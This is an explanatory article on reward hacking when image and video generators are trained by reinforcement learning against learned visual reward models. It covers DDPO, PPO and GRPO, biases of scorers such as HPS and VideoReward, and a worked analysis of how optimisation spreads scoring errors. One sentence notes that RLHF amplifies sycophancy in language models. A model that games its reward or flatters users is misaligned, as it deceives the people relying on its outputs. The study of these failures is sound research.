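# Reward hacking of learned visual reward models in reinforcement learning

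## Training an image or video generator against a learned score

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score it maximises while results on the aim behind that score get worse. Image and video generators became open to it when developers began to fine-tune them by reinforcement learning against a visual reward model, a neural network that takes in a picture or clip and returns one number estimating how much people would like it. In *DanceGRPO*, for example, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX against one such network, HPS-v2.1 (Human Preference Score), and FLUX's score rose from 0.304 to 0.372. Generators trained on this score alone tended to produce unnatural pictures, which the paper calls "oily". FLUX's result also fell from 0.659 to 0.561 on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check a picture for the objects, counts and colours in its prompt.

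In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy, and one complete picture or clip is a rollout. In each round of training, the policy produces rollouts for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. The reward model computes it using patterns it learned from a large collection of human choices between pictures. Some papers call the reward model a critic, but that word also names a different network in one of the standard training algorithms.

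### From noise to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model's network to remove random noise that they have added to pictures in varying amounts. To make a new picture, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network) starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network repeatedly, producing a chain $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$ in which each picture is slightly cleaner than the last and $x_0$ is the finished picture. In most popular samplers, each step is partly random. The network computes a mean for the next picture, and the sampler draws the picture from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around that mean. The network also receives the prompt, $c$, at every step.

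Flow matching, the method behind FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, takes a simpler path from noise to picture. During training the developers mix a real picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in the proportion $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from picture to noise. Generation starts at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps. Recent video generators such as HunyuanVideo do the same with a whole clip instead of a single picture. Xue and colleagues point out that in both families the next state is the current state plus the network's output times the change in noise level.

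Autoregressive image generators generate an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising, much as a language model generates text. Each token is a code for a small piece of the image and counts as one step of the rollout.

### Each denoising step as an action

A reinforcement-learning update requires the probability that the policy assigned to each of its rollouts. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a diffusion model's finished picture, because a vast number of different chains of intermediate pictures could have led to it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate action. The probability of a single step is easy to compute because the step is sampled from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. The method is called denoising diffusion policy optimisation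 (DDPO).

In this scheme the state at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture $x_t$. The action is the next, cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns $r(x_0, c)$, the score of the finished picture for its prompt. The simplest version of the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

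Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $J$ is the average reward, $p_\theta$ is the probability of a step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts. Training raises the probability of each step in a rollout by an amount that depends on the score of the finished picture.

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on several rewards. One run rewarded small JPEG files, another rewarded large ones, and a third used an aesthetics predictor built on 176,000 human ratings. The policy shrank the files by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left, and enlarged them by adding high-frequency noise and sharp edges. Under the aesthetics score, it moved from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. On all three tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression, an older method that treats the whole picture as a single action. That method retrains the model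 on its own outputs, giving more weight to those that scored well. Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimisation, in which a policy drifts too far from its starting point to be useful, though they call it a common issue and refer to it in an appendix.

File size can serve as a reward because the update needs only the value of $r$, not its derivative. The scorer can therefore be a neural network, an object detector or a yes-or-no rule. Methods that backpropagate through the scorer do need the derivative. ReFL, one of these, computes how the score would change with small changes to the picture and uses the result to update the generator's weights. Xue and colleagues object that this requires a differentiable reward model and uses GPU memory inefficiently for video. Both approaches can raise a score substantially. In Xue and colleagues' runs on Stable Diffusion v1.4, HPS-v2.1 rose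 from 0.239 to 0.365 with their own policy-gradient method, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.297 with DDPO.

The two methods plausibly differ in how they expose the policy to a reward model's errors. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy has sampled, so an error has no effect until the policy samples an output that the reward model scores wrongly. Backpropagation follows the gradient of the reward model's score, which may lead towards images the policy would rarely have sampled.

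### The PPO and GRPO updates

The gradient above holds only for rollouts from the current weights, which means a fresh batch of pictures for every update. Pictures are expensive to generate, and most later work therefore takes several updates from each batch and limits how far they can go. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard way to do it, and DDPO's more effective variant borrows its clipping. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey of more than 200 works, give the quantity that PPO maximises as

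$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Their quotient $\rho_t$, the importance ratio, equals 1 before the first update and afterwards measures how much more or less probable the step has become. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline. A positive advantage pushes the step's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. The small number $\epsilon$ sets the width of the clip.

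Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The objective stops increasing once a step with a positive advantage reaches 1.2 times its old probability, or once a step with a negative advantage falls to 0.8 times its old probability. Because the formula takes a minimum, this limit is one-sided. If an update has moved a step's probability the wrong way, say by making a bad step more probable, the clip does not apply, and moving the probability back still increases the objective.

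PPO gets its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward still to come from each state. (This is the network that PPO's literature calls the critic.) Group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, drops the value network and compares rollouts with each other. The policy produces a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt, the reward model scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of picture $i$ is

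$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take four pictures with scores of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.33 and their standard deviation about 0.022, which gives advantages of roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update then makes the last two pictures more probable and the first two less so, with the same clipped formula as in PPO. According to Wu and colleagues, dropping the value network roughly halves the memory and computing cost.

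Every step in generating a picture receives that picture's advantage, regardless of what the step contributed. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider this equal credit one of the method's weaknesses, because the early steps set the overall structure while the late ones refine detail.

Most versions of both algorithms add a charge for moving away from the reference model, the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The full objective is then the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL term:

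$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own outputs of the log ratio between their probability under the policy and their probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this penalty counts against the score. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each step before it computes advantages, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss.

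Clipping acts on the importance ratio, which compares the policy with the version that produced the latest batch, so many small updates can still carry the policy far from the original model. The KL penalty measures divergence from the original model and applies throughout training. Researchers disagree about whether it is worth including. Xue and colleagues omit it by default because they saw little difference without it, whereas Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, found it effective at preventing reward hacking, though it made training longer.

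### Why flow models need an SDE sampler

GRPO needs the pictures in a group to differ, and it needs a probability for every step, but a flow-matching model's usual sampler is deterministic. It solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), in which each state determines the next, so the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture. Different starting noise would still give different pictures, but the policy would have no choices to explore along the way. The probabilities in the importance ratio also require a lot of extra computation under a deterministic sampler.

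Liu and colleagues replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, which adds random noise at each step. One step of the new sampler is

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;z,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted velocity, $\Delta t$ the change in time (negative here, since generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$), $z$ a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ its strength. With $\sigma_t = 0$ the formula falls back to the ordinary sampler. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the network's current estimate of the noise contained in the picture, as one can check by substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$. Each step therefore removes slightly more of the estimated noise than the ODE would and puts new noise in. Liu and colleagues prove that the two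 effects balance, in the sense that at every moment the pictures have the same overall distribution as under the original ODE.

Each step is now a Gaussian draw, as in a diffusion model, so the rest of the method carries over. The KL penalty simplifies to the squared distance between the means that the policy and the reference model predict, divided by twice the variance of the step.

In an experiment on rendering text inside pictures, Liu and colleagues found that reward rose slowly when their noise parameter was 0.1 and faster at 0.7, while raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain. Still more noise ruined the images, and the reward fell to zero. They also cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. They kept all 40 steps for generating images after training. In DanceGRPO, which uses a similar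 SDE, all the rollouts for one prompt start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the noise added during denoising.

This recipe requires the SDE, but the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes several later methods for reinforcement learning on flow models that do without it. DiffusionNFT, for instance, sorts finished pictures into high-scoring and low-scoring ones and trains on the contrast between them, so it doesn't need the probability of individual steps.

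### Reward hacking and ordinary failure to learn

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy reward as hackable if a change from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Hackability in this sense is a property of the two reward functions, regardless of whether anyone has trained a model on them. Researchers who work on image generators generally use "reward hacking" to mean hacking that actually occurs during training. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues use the term when the reward rises while image quality or diversity falls. Diversity belongs in the definition because a policy can learn to render every prompt in the same attractive way.

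Nobody can write down the true reward for pictures, so researchers instead use held-out scores, which are quality measures that played no part in training, or ask people. The conclusion can depend on the measure. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, GenEval fell, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, fell from 0.405 to 0.376. A score from Pick-a-Pic, another model of human preferences, rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.230. The same training on Stable Diffusion v1.4 raised all of these measures, with GenEval rising from 0.421 to 0.521. Artists preferred FLUX's pictures after reinforcement learning in a comparison over 240 prompts, but Xue and colleagues report a single result for FLUX, with no separate figure for the HPS-only model. The evidence of hacking in that model is therefore limited to two automatic measures and sample images of the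 oily look. This is reasonable evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show how much people mind it.

Ordinary failure to learn leaves the proxy reward low, as happened with excess noise in the Flow-GRPO experiment. Black and colleagues describe an untrained model that never managed "a dolphin riding a bike". They expected that training on this prompt alone would hardly ever have improved the model, since no rollout would have earned a reward worth reinforcing. A developer can see such a failure on the training curve, but reward hacking produces a curve that looks like success, so detecting it requires some other measure.

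Odd-looking images are not enough to show reward hacking either. The policy that added high-frequency noise to its images to enlarge the files was doing what its developers had asked. The same noise would count as hacking if the policy had been trained on a preference score.

Wu and colleagues write that policies trained with PPO or GRPO often exploit loopholes in a single score, producing "high-contrast artifacts, repetitive textures, or physically implausible motion" without making users any happier. They attribute this to reward models that each cover one narrow kind of output and capture only part of what people see in it, such as visual appeal or agreement with the prompt. This is a summary of the field in their discussion of open challenges, and they offer no experiment to support it and no citation for any of the three symptoms. The 2026 survey of GRPO introduces the subject in equally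 general terms, stating that late in training, scores keep climbing while artifacts appear, colours become oversaturated and style becomes monotonous. Neither passage reports how often the symptoms occur or links any of them to a particular reward model. Those details have to come from individual training runs.

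## What visual reward models measure and what they miss

PPO and GRPO use only the reward model's score to evaluate an image, so the policy isn't penalized for a fault that leaves the score unchanged. Which faults change the score depends on the reward model's design and training data.

### Preference models built on CLIP and BLIP

HPSv2 and PickScore, two common rewards for image generators, are both retrained versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). OpenCLIP-H is an open version of CLIP, which consists of two encoders. One turns a picture into a vector and the other does the same for a text. CLIP's original training brings the vectors of a picture and its own caption close together and separates those of mismatched pairs. PickScore's output, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes it, is a scaled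 similarity between the two vectors:

$$r(x,c) = s\,\frac{E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $c$ the prompt, $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{txt}}$ the encoders, and $s$ a scale factor. HPSv2 has the same form. ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and combines image and text features through cross-attention before computing a score. All three take a picture and its prompt and return one number.

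Human choices enter through the training loss. The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores of two pictures for the same prompt into the probability that a person will choose the first, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people actually made:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)\big].$$

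The annotator chose picture $x_w$ over $x_l$. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.5 and the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69. If $x_w$ scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If $x_l$ scores 2 higher, the loss is 2.13. PickScore's developers also kept ties. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes their loss as the KL divergence between the recorded preference, which may be a tie, and the predicted one. For a clear choice, it equals the Bradley–Terry loss.

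HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices over 433,760 pairs of generated images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a single annotator made each choice and that the developers used ChatGPT to remove style words from many of the prompts. PickScore's data came from a web application whose users wrote their own prompts and picked one of two results or declared a tie.

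These scores help predict which ordinary pictures people prefer. *ImageReward* (2023) generated 64 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred the pictures selected using ImageReward to Stable Diffusion's normal output in 73.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.2% for PickScore and 67.2% for the first version of HPS.

### Aesthetic predictors, detectors and vision-language models

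The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder. Its developers trained it on human ratings to score pictures from 1 to 10. It does not take the prompt as input, so it does not penalize an attractive picture for showing the wrong subject. MANIQA, a model for assessing image quality, also takes only the picture as input.

An object detector can be used to check whether a picture matches its prompt. Given the picture and the names of objects, the detector returns boxes with a confidence for each. A short program then compares the boxes with the prompt, for example by counting the dogs or testing whether the cup is left of the plate. Detectors learn from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around named objects, so their training doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Grounding DINO, which accepts object names as free text, is a common choice.

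Vision-language models are language models that also accept pictures. A developer can ask one a yes-or-no question about a picture and use the probabilities of the two answers as a score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) build a scorer of this type, ArtifactReward, by asking the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

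$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\mathrm{yes}}-\log p_{\mathrm{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.6, the picture scores 0.67. ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and DeQA, a quality scorer, also use token probabilities. UnifiedReward, another fine-tuned model, outputs its score directly. Most of the visual knowledge in such scorers comes from the underlying model's general training on pictures and text.

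### Video scorers

VideoReward, the scorer of the VideoAlign project, takes in a clip and its prompt and returns separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. Its developers describe it in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025). They compared Bradley–Terry training with regression on absolute marks, and noted that annotators can often still tell which of two clips is better after giving both the same mark. Plain Bradley–Terry training had its own fault, since the model assigned large score differences to many pairs that people had called ties. They therefore adopted a version with a tie parameter $\theta$:

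$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta\,e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta\,e^{r_A}},$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. At their setting of $\theta = 5$, two clips with equal scores each win with probability 1/6 and tie with probability 2/3.

They also found that the same clip could receive different visual-quality scores under different prompts, a problem they call context leakage. They redesigned the model to keep the prompt from affecting scores that should not depend on it.

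VideoReward's overall score is the sum of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, so a strength in one can offset a failure in another. *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) shows a case in which VideoScore, which also adds up its dimension scores, ranked a good-looking clip above one that matched the prompt better. This is a single case, chosen by the developers of a rival scorer.

*VideoScore2* (2025) reports that VideoReward agreed with people's overall preference on 73.7% of the pairs in a standard benchmark when ties were excluded, and on 59.7% when they were included. ImageReward's scores, averaged over sampled frames, agreed on 58.6% and 47.1%. An average over frames doesn't depend on their order, so it cannot measure motion.

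### Local defects

A single preference score for a whole picture can miss small flaws such as a sixth finger or a bent racket handle. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure to penalise local distortions among the causes of reward hacking in visual generation.

Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers rate clean images above flawed ones. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt, in which people had judged one image free of artifacts and the other not. A scorer received 1 for giving the clean image the higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

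| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

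Random scores would give 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.035 on this many pairs, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, which suggests that the flawed images had other qualities these scorers reward. Hong and colleagues do not report matching the images in each pair for colour or composition, so some of the errors may come from those differences rather than from failing to detect the defect. HPS scored the flawed image higher in all four pairs they print. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the clean image 0.2272 and the flawed one 0.2896.

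Grounding DINO and ORM instead gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs, presumably because a misshapen handbag still counts as a handbag. Under GRPO, two rollouts with the same score get the same advantage, so the update does not favour the clean one. When the scores differed, Grounding DINO ranked the clean image first in 46 of 59 cases and ORM did so in 39 of 53.

ArtifactReward's 0.80 needs more caution than the figures in the other rows. Hong and colleagues optimised the wording of the question and left the underlying model's weights unchanged. Their automatic search kept the prompts that performed best on about 200 labelled images, some with artifacts and some without. They describe no held-out split and do not state whether those images overlap with the 202 test pairs. If they do, the search chose its wording partly by its success on the test, and 0.80 is too high an estimate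 for new pictures. Searching over wordings is less likely to memorise examples than training the weights, so ArtifactReward may well still beat ImageReward on images the search did not use, but these figures don't establish by how much.

Scorers that give more detailed feedback need more detailed labels. *MagicMirror* (2025) provides 340,000 generated images on which people marked specific kinds of artifact. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes ImageDoctor, a scorer that returns a heatmap of defects instead of a single number.

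### Rankings without an absolute standard

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every picture for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the training data cannot determine which score means "good enough". The missing zero point does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. A more serious problem is that pairwise annotation discards information about absolute quality. Someone who must choose between two portraits with mangled hands will decide by the lighting or the face, and the data will record that preference but not that both pictures were unacceptable. Wang and colleagues make the related point that pairwise losses may ignore the absolute distribution of the data and so reward superficial features. SoliReward, a video scorer, addresses this by having annotators judge each clip on its own.

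### Pictures outside the training data

A scorer's training pictures come from the generators available when its developers collected the votes, and optimisation then moves the policy away from those pictures. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing a policy into regions of the output space that the scorer's training data covers sparsely, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. Progress in image generation creates a milder form of the same gap. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that the datasets behind PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 consist mostly of lower-quality images, and that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP score richly detailed images too low.

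They trace the second problem to what CLIP measures. They divide the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and the visual information beyond the text, $I(v\mid t)$, and they approximate CLIP's score as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain picture that shows 8 of them and adds 2 others scores $8/\sqrt{10\cdot 10} = 0.80$. A richer picture that shows 9 and adds 21 others scores only $9/\sqrt{10 \cdot 30} = 0.52$, though it matches the prompt better. The formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP computes an angle between vectors, and the paper does not measure the quantities that the formula uses instead.

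Ba and colleagues used language models to expand 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data, generated images from the longer prompts with recent models, and treated each new image as better than both original images for that prompt. PickScore ranked the new image above the better of the two originals in 75.4% of cases, HPSv2 in 71.6%, ImageReward in 58.0% and unmodified CLIP in 52.8%. The preference models usually ranked the detailed image first, a less dramatic result than the paper's claim that basic images typically score higher. Training on human choices appears to remove much of CLIP's penalty on detail, though less in ImageReward.

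Ba and colleagues' own scorers reached 100% on the same comparison, but the scorers had been trained on images made in the same way and may have learned to recognise images from the newer generators. On pairs that people had voted on, their best scorer reached 66.4%, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

A reward model seems to guide training better when it covers a wider range of generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) presents a scorer meant for generators of all strengths and tests it by training the generator Qwen-Image twice with the same Flow-GRPO settings, once on the new scorer and once on its predecessor, HPSv3. Twelve annotators compared the resulting images on 100 prompts and preferred those from the generator trained on the new scorer in 77.5% of comparisons.

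### Shortcuts in the labels

Votes differ for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as haste or one annotator's tastes. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that inconsistent labels lead video reward models to learn superficial shortcuts. Some developers clean their data before training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, after the developers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts.

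Cleaning doesn't help when the voters share a preference that has little to do with the task. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used a generative editor to vary attributes of photographed faces one at a time and scored every version with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with the scores of the preference models PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS. The two controls, CLIP and the LAION predictor, had not learned from preference votes and did not show this pattern, which suggests that it came from the votes.

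For video, the shortcut can be the generator's identity. When annotators compare clips from a strong and a weak generator, they usually prefer the strong one's clip, whatever quality they were meant to judge. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoVRBench* that the names of the two generators alone predict 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench, a collection of such comparisons. A predictor that never sees the video can therefore do better on such benchmarks than most current reward models, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that a reward model measures motion or detail.

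### Measured colour biases

HPS is the reward model most clearly shown to favour strong colour. *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied only the saturation of 20 photographs from the MS-COCO collection and computed rank correlations between saturation and several preference scores. The correlation was positive for most prompts. HPSv2's score also rose with the guidance scale, a sampler setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture and tends to make colours more intense. HPSv3 still shows signs of the problem. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a case where the prompt asks for a black-and-white picture and HPSv3 favours an attractive colour one.

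The results for PickScore conflict. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) tuned inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, on preference labels from different scorers. It concluded that PickScore favours dim light, sparse composition and muted colour, in contrast to HPSv2. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the tuned models' outputs, and the result varies between models. In the follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), one inpainting model's outputs measured 81.3 for colour after tuning with HPSv2 and 70.6 after tuning with PickScore, while another's measured 71.0 and 69.8.

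*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested this more directly by applying graded edits to images and recording how four scorers responded. Most edits lowered most scores, but strong blur raised PickScore's, and rotating an image's hues slightly raised ImageReward's. On the paper's index, where a negative value means that the edit raised the score, PickScore had −0.354 for blur and ImageReward had −0.040 for hue rotation. So there is good evidence that HPS rewards vivid colour, but much less evidence that PickScore or ImageReward does. Developers can also reduce such sensitivity during training. The Arena model's developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added pixel noise.

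### Frame order and stutter

Li and colleagues built their benchmark to avoid the generator shortcut. They changed one property of a generated clip, so the correct answer is known without a vote. For one change, they cut the clip into six segments and shuffled them. For another, they held frames so that the motion stuttered. Both altered versions contain only frames from the original clip, so the appearance of individual frames is of little help in identifying the correct answer.

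People chose the original over the shuffled clip in all 45 pairs they rated. VideoReward, the best of nine reward models, did so in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs. Six of the nine scored at or below the 50% expected from guessing, although ties counted as errors. On stuttering clips, VideoReward scored 71.6% and people scored 93%. Giving VideoReward more frames raised its best result to 82.3% on stuttering clips but only to 66.1% on shuffled clips.

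Those figures use VideoReward's separate motion score, and a developer who trains on the overall score gets an even weaker signal. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) compared scorers with human votes on 90 trials in which clips had their motion suppressed or faked. VideoReward's overall score agreed with the majority vote in 53% of trials, and VideoScore v1.1 did in 46%.

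## How optimisation spreads a scoring error

When a reward model scores a flawed picture above a clean one, the error does no harm until training uses the score. How common flawed pictures then become depends on the size of the error, how often the reference model made such pictures, and how strong the optimisation is. A short calculation combines these factors for the usual objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

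### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt $c$ and suppose that the policy could give any probability to any finished picture $x$. Its objective for that prompt is

$$\sum_x \pi(x\mid c)\,r(x,c)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x\mid c)\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}.$$

Because $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_x \pi(x\mid c)\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}.$$

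The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values over all pictures add up to some number $Z(c)$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z(c)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

and turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference model with each picture's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score, which is why researchers call it an exponential tilt.

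*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why language models often agree more with users' mistakes after training on human preferences. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to robots trained on visual reward models and tests its predictions in experiments.

The formula is easiest to read as a ratio between two pictures $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt:

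$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

In the handbag example from Hong and colleagues, HPS scored the flawed picture 0.0624 higher than the clean one. If the reference model made both equally often, the optimal policy would make the flawed one 1.9 times as often at $\beta=0.1$ and about 500 times as often at $\beta=0.01$. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, since dividing every score by ten changes the policy in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, and two pictures with the same score keep the ratio they had under the reference model.

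### Weak and strong pressure

A developer usually cares about kinds of picture, such as malformed ones, more than about single pictures. If the reference model makes kind $k$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)$, its share under the optimal policy is

$$p_\beta(k)=p_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid k\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

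When $\beta$ is large, the pressure to raise the score is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The share then becomes approximately

$$p_\beta(k)\approx p_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\Big(1+\frac{\bar r_k-\bar r}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the mean score of kind $k$ and $\bar r$ the mean score of all the reference model's pictures for the prompt. So under weak pressure a kind of picture becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. A faulty kind can spread even if the reward model scores it below clean pictures, as long as the reference model also makes enough poor pictures to hold the mean down.

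The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a garish portrait's score is compared with the mean score of other portraits for the same prompt, not with that of landscapes. Luo and colleagues narrow the comparison further for cases where a policy can exchange one kind of output only for certain others. In that case, a kind becomes more common relative to those others if its mean score exceeds theirs, regardless of the mean score of all other outputs.

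An invented example shows what happens as optimisation pressure grows. Suppose that 60% of the reference model's pictures for a prompt are clean, 10% are over-saturated and 30% are malformed. The reward model scores them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.44. People would give the clean and malformed pictures the same scores as the reward model, but would give the over-saturated ones only 0.3.

| $\beta$ | Clean | Over-saturated | Malformed | Mean score | Mean value to people | KL |
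|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 19% | 17% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 77% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.32 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 99% or 101%.)

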